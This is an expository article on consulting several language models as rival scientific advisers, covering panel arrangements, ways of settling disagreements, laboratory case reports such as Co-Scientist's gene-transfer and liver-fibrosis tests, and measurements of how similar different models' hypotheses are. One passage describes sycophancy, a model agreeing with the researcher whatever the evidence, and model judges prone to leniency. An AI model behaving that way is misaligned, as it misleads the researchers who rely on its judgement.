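# Several language models as rival advisers in science: generating hypotheses and testing them against data

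## Consulting several models: terms and basic arrangements

A language model can serve as a scientific adviser. A researcher describes an observation, the model proposes explanations for it or experiments that would test them, and the researcher decides what to do in the laboratory. A single model may miss the right explanation, so some researchers put the same question to two or more different models, called a panel, and compare the answers. How much the extra models add depends on how differently they answer. When they disagree, the researcher needs a way to find out which explanation is right. Scientists had learned a good deal about how to do this long before language models existed.

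Many systems that their developers present as teams of AI scientists are multi-agent systems, not panels. They run several model instances, each with an assigned role, and very often every instance is of the same model, so five chemists in a transcript may all be the same model.

### Why models vary, and why they may not vary enough

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment in a text. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. To write an answer, the software draws a fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. The user can often adjust the amount of randomness. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on open-ended questions, drawing 50 answers per model to each question. It left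 the models' probabilities unaltered (a "temperature" of 1.0) but limited each draw to the most likely fragments, those that together held 90% of the probability. Repeated answers from one model all come from the same distribution, so a hypothesis to which the model gives almost no probability will rarely appear, even if the user asks many times. Researchers consult a panel of models in the hope that another developer's model will favor different hypotheses.

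In the position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Models learn their science from published literature, but journals favour positive results and tidy conclusions, and failed syntheses and the unwritten tricks of laboratory work mostly go unpublished. Human raters then compare a model's answers, and developers train it further to make the preferred kind more probable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which such training measurably narrowed the range of a model's output. They add that expert raters probably know the same literature the model learned from, so this second stage pushes towards the consensus that the first stage already favoured. Training on text written by other models can also pass one model's habits to the next.

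All these routes are plausible, but nobody has established how much each contributes. Jiang and colleagues say that the causes of the similarity they measured remain unclear because developers keep their training details private. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity would appear between any two texts answering the same prompt, because they share a topic and a format even where their ideas differ. But they also find some similarity that this does not explain.

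### Hypothesis, prediction, experiment

A hypothesis is a claim about how some part of the world works. A prediction is what someone should observe, in stated circumstances, if the claim is true. An experiment brings those circumstances about and records what happens. *Strong Inference* (1964), by the biophysicist John R. Platt, illustrates all three with a case from chemistry. Benzene has a ring of six carbon atoms. One hypothesis was that single and double bonds alternate around the ring, and another was that all six bonds are equivalent. These are rival hypotheses, which are explanations of the same facts that cannot all be true. If the bonds alternate, there should be five different compounds in which other groups replace two of benzene's hydrogen atoms, but if the bonds are equivalent, there should be three. Chemists found three, about 50 years before X-ray and infrared measurements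 could confirm that the bonds are equivalent.

The advice to consider several hypotheses at once is older still. *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture by the geologist Chamberlin that *Science* printed in 1890, describes what goes wrong when an investigator has only one. A hasty explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted theory, then a "ruling theory". Along the way, its author unconsciously grows fond of it, dwells on the facts that fit and overlooks the others. A single "working hypothesis", used only to guide the search for facts, is better, but Chamberlin thought it very easily becomes a ruling theory. He therefore wanted the investigator to consider every rational explanation from the start and become "the parent of a family of hypotheses", favoring none.

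In Chamberlin's own example, geologists of his day disagreed about whether the Great Lakes basins were old river valleys with blocked outlets, hollows dug by glaciers, or places where the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed and that the real task was to measure the share of each. So the hypotheses on a list are not necessarily rivals, and someone has to state them precisely enough that they compete.

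Platt turned the attitude into a routine. The researcher lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and then starts again with finer hypotheses about whatever survives. Platt also offered a test that works on any proposal, whether from a person or a model, which is to ask what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, or what hypothesis a given experiment would disprove. From Chamberlin he took the idea that disproof hurts less when the hypotheses don't belong to anyone. This favours a panel of models, since the researcher did not come up with its suggestions, but it does not guarantee that the set of hypotheses is complete.

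Platt believed that this routine explained why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) criticises him on several grounds, the first being that he never showed that the more successful sciences used the method more often. This objection is fair, since Platt himself concedes that selected crucial experiments can be found in every field. Real results are also noisy, so few exclude a hypothesis outright and most only make it less probable. From here on, a decisive experiment therefore means a test whose likely result differs strongly between the rival hypotheses. Statisticians can calculate how much they should expect to learn from such a test (the expected information gain). Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, see a similar shift in statistics, connecting the method of multiple hypotheses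 with the debate over whether to test a null hypothesis or select among several models.

### One question, six arrangements

Suppose a laboratory makes a ceramic meant to carry lithium ions in a solid-state battery. A simulation predicted high conductivity, but the measured value is a tenth of that. Bisht and colleagues, who use such materials as their running example, mention several possible causes: the boundaries between the ceramic's crystal grains may resist the flow of ions, an unwanted second compound may have formed during firing, or the simulation may rest on a wrong assumption. As with the Great Lakes, all of these could be at work together. They are rivals because the laboratory is asking which one accounts for most of the shortfall.

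The simplest arrangement sends the same question to several different models without showing any of them another's answer. For example, three of four models might give the grain boundaries as the cause and the fourth the simulation. Such a comparison is meaningful only if the models are treated equally. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) put its questions to 16 models from ten families through one gateway, fixed the exact version of each, and dropped a seventeenth model because no provider allowed its built-in reasoning step to be switched off. Some of the 16 came from the same family, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some models differed less from each other than others did.

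Questioning the models separately rules out copying, but the three models may still agree for a bad reason. A shared blind spot is an error or omission common to models from different developers. Perhaps none of the four models suggested a poor contact between the ceramic and the electrodes, which would have spoiled the measurement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whatever the evidence. If the laboratory wrote "we suspect the grain boundaries" in its question, the three models' agreement on grain boundaries may be very weak evidence.

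Voting keeps the most common of such separate answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model writes several candidate solutions to a problem, and a panel of four models, each from a different developer, selects among them. Three sizes of one developer's model, Qwen, serve as a control to show whether using different developers matters. The problems come from mathematics contests, graduate science tests and similar sources, where an answer is right or wrong and a program can check whether two answers match. With explanations of a faulty ceramic, someone must first decide which ones amount to the same idea. A vote then discards the lone suggestion about the simulation, which may be the one the laboratory needed. Merging the lists and deleting duplicates keeps that suggestion, so merging is the natural choice for a researcher following Chamberlin. Voting and merging also work on repeated answers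 from a single model, so a reported "consensus" need not involve a panel.

In a debate, the models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The participants can be different models or copies of one. Debate lets the model that blamed the simulation explain its reasoning and lets the others look for flaws in it. It can also lead to conformity, a model's tendency to adopt the answers it sees from other models. If the dissenting model switches its answer after reading three answers about grain boundaries, the laboratory gets a unanimous answer without any new measurements.

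Role-play reads much like debate but normally uses one model. *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?*, a feature in *Nature* (Jones, 2025), describes the Virtual Lab, built at Stanford University on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Virtual Lab starts with a principal investigator and a critic, and the user adds specialists by writing a short description of each. The battery laboratory might add a ceramicist, an electrochemist and an expert on simulations, and receive a record of their meeting a few minutes later. Google's Co-Scientist likewise runs six agents with fixed functions on one model, Gemini 2.0. James Zou, whose group built the Virtual Lab, found that adding a critic to a conversation raised GPT-4o's score on graduate-level science tests by a couple of percentage points. But one tester, the cancer researcher Francisco Barriga, said that the characters never interrupt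 or argue. Role-play may also have a more basic limit, since Bisht and colleagues argue that a critic can only reorder ideas that the underlying model has already produced. They cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the choice of base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success, and the agents and tools built around it for 1.5%.

A ranking tournament compares hypotheses with one another and orders them by a judge's verdicts. *Before the Action* (2026) presents a tournament called HypoArena, which takes hypotheses from Claude, GPT and other model families, ranks them with model judges, and compares the results with the preferences of human annotators. In one mode, the competing models may use 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which is related to Chamberlin's method. *Teaching Language Models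 to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to pick the better of two research ideas before anyone runs the experiments, so that a laboratory can start with a shortlist. A tournament can also rank the output of a single model. Either way, the battery laboratory gets an order in which to test its hypotheses, but the one ranked first, such as the grain boundaries, may still have nothing to do with the problem.

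The last arrangement, a closed loop, sends results back to the model before it chooses the next experiment. In the battery case, the next experiment might measure conductivity in a single crystal, which has no grain boundaries. If the conductivity rises to the predicted value, the simulation is not at fault. If it stays low, the boundaries cannot be the main cause, and the next test must distinguish among the remaining explanations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments to discriminate among them, ran the experiments itself and then revised the probability of each hypothesis, all without a language model. A loop therefore needs only one adviser, though it can include a panel. It also needs a laboratory or a simulator,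 and most projects stop before testing their hypotheses. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers, of which 50 generated hypotheses or ideas and only 16 went on to test them.

### What can settle the matter

None of the first five arrangements gives the laboratory a way to determine which explanation is true. For that it needs an arbiter. The candidates below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, since a careless new measurement can be worth less than good existing data.

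1. A new experiment. No model can have seen the result, because it does not exist yet, and King adds that nature, unlike a human opponent, is not trying to deceive anyone. The result still needs reading. An electrical measurement on a ceramic mixes the effects of the grains, their boundaries and the electrode contacts, and it takes experience to separate them.

2. A result withheld from the models. The laboratory may have measured the single crystal last month and told nobody. This is nearly as good as a new experiment, provided that no hint of the answer has slipped into the question or the background papers. A group at Imperial College London had an unpublished result of this kind in hand when it tried out Co-Scientist, as Jones reports.

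3. Archived data. These are cheap and plentiful, and they allow hundreds of checks where a laboratory could afford three. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), for instance, checks models' hypotheses against two public machine-learning benchmarks. The trouble is that a model may have met the data, or a paper discussing them, during training, and then a correct answer shows memory and not judgement.

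4. A simulation. It answers quickly and as often as anyone likes, but only within its own assumptions. In the battery example the simulation is one of the suspects, so it can hardly be the judge. The gap between computed and real materials can be wide: of the 2.2 million crystal structures that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted, other researchers had independently made 736 by the time of publication, according to Bisht and colleagues.

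5. Expert ratings. Specialists can spot nonsense, and they know things that never reached print. They also share the assumptions of their field. When Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982, crystallographers held such a pattern to be impossible and met it with hostility for years. He later won the Nobel Prize for it. A panel of experts would presumably have given his hypothesis a low score.

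6. A model judge. It is the cheapest arbiter and the easiest to fool, since it may have the same blind spots as the models it is judging. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, a survey, find model evaluators prone to leniency and weak at recognising novelty. A lot also depends on which models do the judging. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses*, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus together told true claims from false ones on one benchmark with a score of 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Claude Sonnet in place of Opus, the score was 0.74.

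## Case reports: model proposals taken to the laboratory

The strongest tests of a model's proposal are a new experiment and a comparison with a result withheld from the models, but both are slow and expensive, so laboratories have used them on only a handful of proposals at a time. In the best-known cases, the laboratory consulted a single system, usually one model in many roles. Two other groups consulted panels of several models, but neither ran a new experiment on the panel's choice.

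### How a piece of DNA crosses between bacterial species

José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, study stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein head, or capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which latches on to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail fits only certain bacteria, so a phage often infects just one species or strain. The stretches of DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), make their own heads but no tails, and they carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. Biologists had found identical cf-PICIs in many species and could not explain how they got there.

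After years of experiments, the group found that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages, as Imperial College London explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. A head with a foreign tail can inject its DNA into whatever species that tail fits. Before publishing this, Penadés put the group's question to Co-Scientist, Google's multi-agent system. A pending patent had delayed publication, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), and nobody on the team had shared the results, as the BBC reports in *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*.

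*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes how the system works. The researcher types a goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent splits it into tasks. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by staging a debate with itself. A reflection agent reviews the drafts, with access to web search, and a proximity agent groups similar ones. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each a chess-style rating. An evolution agent rewrites and combines the highly rated ones, a meta-review agent passes recurring criticisms back to the other agents, and the cycle repeats. All of these agents run on Gemini (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026), so the same model writes, reviews and ranks the hypotheses. The system could use other developers' models, but the laboratory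 tests used the Gemini version.

After two days Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICIs reach new hosts through "capsid-tail interactions", in which their heads join the tails of a wide range of phages (Dolan, 2025, *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*). Costa called it "a mirror of the experimental results". The system itself ranked this hypothesis first, so the researchers could not have used their knowledge of the answer to pick it from the five. But they already knew the answer when they wrote the question, and they decided what background to supply.

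The main objection to the test is that this background left Co-Scientist only one step from the answer. A participant in the online discussion *sparks of original thought* points to a *New Scientist* report about the group's earlier work. In 2023 the group had published a paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and Co-Scientist received this paper with the question. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered, but had not published, that the heads can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist may have taken that step simply because it did not apply the restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that everything was already in print, though in separate pieces.

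One can reply that the researchers had the same pieces, knew the field far better than most people, and still did not put them together for a long time. An adviser that drops an unnecessary assumption is useful, even if it does so out of ignorance. I find both points persuasive as far as they go, but

 the test says little about how Co-Scientist would serve a group that does not yet know the answer, because such a group would not know which of its papers to supply. The popular comparison of two days with ten years is also unfair. The group's years went partly into proving the mechanism in the laboratory, which Co-Scientist did not do.

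Penadés said that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his group was now working on one it had never considered. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025), the *Cell* paper on the test, also reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research. These may be more useful to the laboratory than the match, which gave it an answer it already had, though opening a line of research does not show that the hypothesis behind it is correct.

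The *Cell* paper also compares Co-Scientist with other language models. Dolan, who does not name them, reports that none of them produced the correct hypothesis. A laboratory that took a vote among all these systems would have rejected it. Co-Scientist spent two days searching, criticising and rewriting, and this extra effort may explain the difference, so the comparison does not show that Gemini contains knowledge the other models lack.

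### Liver fibrosis: three targets against two

Gary Peltz, of Stanford University School of Medicine, asked Co-Scientist a question he could not yet answer, which was how a drug might reduce liver fibrosis by acting on epigenomic mechanisms, the chemical changes that alter a gene's activity without altering its DNA sequence. Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a chronically diseased liver, and doctors have very few treatments for it. Peltz's single, carefully written prompt also named the experimental method. His laboratory grows hepatic organoids, small three-dimensional cultures derived from stem cells and containing several of the liver's cell types. When the researchers add TGF-beta, a molecule that promotes scarring, the organoids develop a form of fibrosis.

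Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of target, all proteins that help control which genes are active: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNA methyltransferase 1 (DNMT1) and bromodomain protein 4 (BRD4). According to Gottweis and colleagues, experts selected these three from the top of its ranking. It also suggested ways to run the experiment, such as sequencing RNA from single cells to see how a drug affects each cell type, and the laboratory adopted some of them. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 strongly reduced fibrosis in the organoids. Drugs against DNMT1 did not, and one of them was too toxic to use. One of the HDAC drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment, and it also seemed to stimulate the growth of healthy liver cells.

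This is the only one of the three laboratory tests in the *Nature* paper in which a scientist's proposals went through the same assay. Peltz chose two further targets from the literature, and drugs against them did not reduce fibrosis. Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did, but these numbers are tiny. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work, and three of the five had been assigned to Co-Scientist at random, it would have received both good ones three times in ten. Dolan explains that Peltz chose his two targets because they had more published support, so the test compared Co-Scientist's proposals with the best-documented ideas and not necessarily with a specialist's best guess.

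Co-Scientist's vorinostat idea was already in the literature, but almost nobody had followed it up. Peltz searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found over 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis. Seven of them mentioned vorinostat, and only two were studies of it as a treatment for fibrosis. Peltz, who was writing a grant application on the same subject, said that the output surprised him. His group is still gathering data on whether vorinostat can reduce established fibrosis, which is what a patient would need.

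### Leukaemia drugs and an eye disease

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer, then tested some of its proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, in the laboratory. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, preferring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the viability of leukaemia cells, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

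The usual measure of a drug's strength in such a test is its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition. A lower IC50 means a stronger drug. Binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and a much higher one in TK6, the non-leukaemic control line. A phase II clinical trial had already tested binimetinib alone in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had relapsed and carried a RAS mutation, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to patients who had not yet had treatment, but a test on cell lines cannot show whether the drug would work better in them.

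In the next, harder round, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against AML and gave it no expert feedback while it worked. Experts then selected three candidates for testing, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. Its IC50 was 10 nanomolar in the leukaemia line KG-1a and 180 in the control cells, an 18-fold gap that the paper emphasises. In NOMO-1 it was 144, not far below the control. In HL-60 and MOLM-13 it was 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 was more potent against the control cells than against two of the four leukaemia lines. The other two candidates, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13, the line in which KIRA6 was also weakest. Three of the five familiar drugs succeeded, compared with one of the three unfamiliar ones. That is roughly what one would expect, though with so few drugs the difference could easily be chance.

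The team also tested seven drug combinations proposed by Co-Scientist. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs in a combination mostly strengthened each other's effects. In KG-1a cells, some combinations did this, but in others the drugs interfered with each other, so a laboratory using only one of these cell lines would have judged the proposals differently depending on which line it had.

The leukaemia work lacked a comparison set of drugs that neither Co-Scientist nor the oncologists had picked. Without one, nobody can say how much the ranking and the oncologists each contributed, or how many approved drugs would have harmed these cells anyway.

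In a separate evaluation, Google gave the same research goals to Co-Scientist, two ordinary Gemini models and OpenAI's o1. Biomedical experts had written 15 goals, and for 11 of them they ranked the four systems' proposals from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had ranked at random, each system would have averaged 2.5, so the lead was slight, and Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies. Nobody tested the competing proposals in a laboratory, which would have been a more interesting comparison for anyone thinking of consulting several models.

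Robin, a multi-agent system from the company FutureHouse, handles a little more of the research cycle. Its agents propose hypotheses and experiments, interpret the results and then update the hypotheses. AACR's *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a test of Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the retina. AACR does not say which models the agents run on. Starting from a general query about the causes of the disease, Robin proposed increasing phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow and digest debris, and identified drugs that might do so. Experts judged which of its proposals were most feasible. One of the drugs increased phagocytosis in cultured cells, but this does not show that it helps patients' sight.

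FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the time needed to reach an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. The estimate covers the reading and planning; the laboratory work takes as long as before. Robin also needed human help because it could not write experimental protocols precisely enough for people to follow, and Finch, the agent that analyses data, needed very exact instructions from specialists.

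### GPT-4 and the breast cancer cells

*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler and in some ways more informative trial of an older model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The team included Ross King, whose robot Adam had tested its own hypotheses about yeast long before. The researchers asked GPT-4 for new pairs of drugs that would together act against MCF7, a widely used line of breast cancer cells, while sparing MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs in which neither drug was a cancer drug, which the researchers took as a possible sign that it had misunderstood the request. They found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, and they tested all 12.

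A score above zero means that a pair of drugs did more than the better of the two did alone. Five of the 12 pairs scored above zero. The best were itraconazole (for fungal infections) with atenolol (a heart drug) at 4.83, simvastatin (for cholesterol) with disulfiram (for alcoholism) at 3.29, and dipyridamole (a blood thinner) with mebendazole (for parasitic worms) at 2.49.

The main result is that these three beat both positive controls, pairs of established breast cancer drugs, but the controls set a low standard. One scored 1.02 and the other −2.59, and nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs beat the weaker one. Doctors may combine two drugs because each works well, whether or not they strengthen each other in a dish. GPT-4 had also chosen the controls, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues admit that choosing them without its help might have been wiser.

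GPT-4 gave a reason for every pair, and some of the reasons make little sense. It suggested that cimetidine would help disulfiram by reducing gastric acid, but the drugs were tested on cells in a dish, where there is no gastric acid to reduce. That pair scored −3.06. A pair that scored well could easily have an equally bad reason behind it, since the experiment tests whether two drugs work together, not why. To learn why simvastatin helps disulfiram, a laboratory would need another experiment that tests rival explanations.

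The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. It proposed four, of which three had positive scores (1.81, 1.53 and 0.56) and one scored −2.49. That is a better rate than the earlier five out of 12, and an early example of a model using laboratory feedback. But GPT-4 had mainly recombined drugs that the first round had shown to be toxic to the cancer cells or selective for them over healthy cells, and a person with the same summary might well have done the same. No one ran a second set of proposals without the feedback for comparison. None of the new pairs came near the best scores of the first round. The group retested three pairs, but not the highest-scoring pair from the first round, itraconazole with atenolol. Simvastatin with disulfiram held up well on retesting, scoring 4.75.

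The study also gives some idea of how easily drugs harm cells in a dish. GPT-4's first 12 pairs contained 19 different drugs, one of which was also used in a negative control. Of the other 18, 12 were toxic to the cancer cells and 11 reduced the viability of the non-cancerous ones, in some cases only at the highest dose. GPT-4 chose these drugs, so they are not a representative sample of drugs in general. Still, the number that harmed cells is a reason to want comparison drugs before concluding much from the three leukaemia successes out of five.

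### Two real panels

In *From gene modules to gene markers*, Syed Ahamed Kabeer, Subba and colleagues (2025) used language models to help choose a gene for a blood test that would measure a few genes instead of thousands. The gene had to represent a group of 17 whose activity rises and falls together. The group is associated with plasma cells, which make antibodies. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude each scored all 17 genes from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including the evidence linking the gene to plasma cells, its use as a clinical marker and its status as a drug target. The study also used Consensus GPT, a research assistant with access to over 200 million papers. Consensus GPT is also built on GPT-4, so the three tools relied on models from two developers.

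Both models picked the same top five genes out of 17. Two random picks of five would match once in 6,188 times, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But it is weaker support for those five genes than it looks, because the criteria give higher scores for published evidence and a zero to any gene with none. Some of the 17 have placeholder names such as LOC649923, which suggests that little has been written about them. Two models trained on the same literature would favour the same well-studied genes, whether or not those are the best markers.

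Among the top five genes, GPT-4 ranked CD38 first and Claude 3.5 ranked TNFRSF17 first. TNFRSF17 had the highest average score across the two models. Consensus GPT then rescored the five while a human expert checked its references and asked it to revise where they were inadequate. CD38 and TNFRSF17 remained the top two. To choose between them, the researchers used three existing datasets that their group had deposited earlier, checking whether each gene was active enough to measure reliably and how closely it followed the average of the 17 genes. On that basis they chose CD38, with TNFRSF17 and another gene as good alternatives.

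So the data took precedence over the panel's average, as one would want. The example is a mild one, though, because both genes could be good markers at once and so were not strictly rival hypotheses. The test also used archived data, and GPT-4 itself did the filtering. Still, the case shows how a laboratory can use a panel to shorten a list and then rank the remaining candidates by measurement.

In *HybridQuestion* (February 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues asked six models to name the most important breakthroughs of 2025 and the most important research questions for 2026, in fields from physics to economics. Three of the models were American (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three were Chinese (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and Kimi K2 Thinking). For each list, each model proposed 100 candidates. The six models then cast 100 votes each on the combined 600, and the 100 candidates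 with the most votes went forward. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the bias of any one model. The vote also removes candidates that only one model found important.

The panel had no role after that. In the next round, 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents, all with equal votes, cut the 100 candidates to 30. In the last round, ten professors and 30 agents chose the final ten, and each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's. All 100 agents were GPT-5, with different specialisms and backgrounds written into their instructions. GPT-5 therefore had 70% of the vote in the larger of these two cuts.

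In the final round on artificial intelligence, which the paper analyses in detail, seven of the ten professors voted for a question about how to build common evaluation standards that reflect how reliable a system is in the real world. None of the 30 agents voted for it, though thirty specialists with different backgrounds would probably have produced at least one vote. The professors and the agents agreed much more closely about past breakthroughs than about future questions. On a measure that is zero when two groups spread their votes identically, the distance between them was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. One would expect this of models trained on published text, because the literature has already discussed the breakthroughs. No laboratory experiment could settle who was right about the questions, because a vote on importance is not a testable prediction.

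### The proposals nobody tested

The laboratory cases look different once the untested proposals are counted.

| Case | Proposals | Tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene transfer | 5 | 1, already confirmed | Matched | Other language models |
| Liver fibrosis | Top 3, chosen by experts | 3 | 2 worked | 2 targets chosen by Peltz; neither worked |
| Leukaemia, first round | 30 shown to experts | 5 | 3 worked | No other drugs |
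| Leukaemia, harder round | A ranked list | 3 | 1 worked | No other drugs |
| Breast cancer, first round | 12 | 12 | 5 positive scores | 4 control pairs chosen by GPT-4 |
| Breast cancer, after feedback | 4 | 4 | 3 positive scores | No proposals made without feedback |

Only the breast cancer study tested everything the model proposed. In the first leukaemia round, the oncologists left 25 candidates untested. Their selection may have contributed to the three successes, or it may have excluded drugs that would have done better. A laboratory could find out by testing a few rejected candidates alongside the chosen ones, plus a few drugs drawn at random from the same list of 2,300. This would cost more and use some of the budget on drugs nobody expects to work, which is presumably why it rarely happens.

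A second kind of selection happens before anyone writes a paper. A group that asks a model for ideas, tests two and gets nothing has little reason to publish, and the bias towards positive results that Bisht and colleagues describe in the scientific literature should also affect papers about AI advisers. Case reports can show that a model sometimes proposes something that works, but not how often this happens.

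### When the model may already have the answer

A confirmed proposal may reflect little reasoning if the model had already encountered the answer. The answer may have been in its training data or in hints from the researcher, such as the 2023 paper in the gene-transfer case, or the model may have found it through web search while working on the question. Other users may also have described unpublished work in conversations that the developer later used for training.

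The last possibility came up in a dispute in September 2026. Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory in which Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them. It said the laboratory had made its first discovery. MIT Technology Review reports in *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) that a system of 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. All 950 agents were Claude, so this was a very large multi-agent system and not a panel.

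Some biologists were angry. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed it. On this view, the hard part is working out what the enzyme does and making it do something useful. Priority was also in question, because a group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (September 2026).

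Even if the Copenhagen group is right about what it shared, the 950 agents may not have used it. A conversation with one instance of a model does not by itself reach the others. The findings would have had to enter the training data or a document that the agents could search. Outsiders cannot check whether they entered the training data, because the developer holds that data and the records of conversations. Penadés and Costa could better judge their own test, because they knew what they had published and when. Critics could also read the 2023 paper and decide how large a step remained.

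## Controlled comparisons: how far models differ and which errors they share

Case reports rarely show what a second model would have added, because the laboratory usually asked only one. To find out, researchers ask many models the same questions, often many times, and compare the answers. In the studies below, no model saw another's answer before giving its own, so conformity cannot explain the similarities between their answers.

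### The hypothesis hivemind

Bisht and colleagues ran such a comparison and called it the "hypothesis hivemind". They tested three models from each of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI), ranging from small models such as GPT-5 Nano to larger ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read 50 papers from a 2025 workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 recent papers from *PLOS Biology*. After reading a paper in full, a model had to write a new one-sentence hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did this ten times per paper, starting afresh each time.

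In a second task, used as a baseline, the models saw only a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out which hypothesis the experiments were testing. That question has a right answer, so good models should agree on it. The two tasks together produced 24,480 hypotheses.

Bisht and colleagues used an embedding model to compare so many sentences. The model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

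| Average similarity of two hypotheses | Materials, new | Biology, new | Materials, baseline | Biology, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two models, one developer | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Two developers | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

New hypotheses were more varied than answers to the baseline task. But two hypotheses from different developers' models were almost as similar as two from the same model. Switching to another model from the same developer accounted for most of the small drop in similarity, and switching developers as well lowered similarity by only another 0.02. By this measure, a laboratory that consults two Claude models gets nearly as much variety as one that consults Claude and GPT.

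### Counting distinct ideas

Bisht and colleagues used the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, to measure the effective number of distinct ideas in a list. An average similarity does not give this number. To calculate the score, one takes the square table of similarities between all n texts, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting table (the amounts of variation along its independent directions) add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn. If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1; if no text has any similarity to another, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

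For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two materials hypotheses from different developers have an average similarity of 0.64, which gives eigenvalues of 0.82 and 0.18, an entropy of 0.47 and a score of about 1.60. Two from the same model have a similarity of 0.72 and a score of about 1.50, so using a second developer raises the score by about 0.1, or a tenth of an idea.

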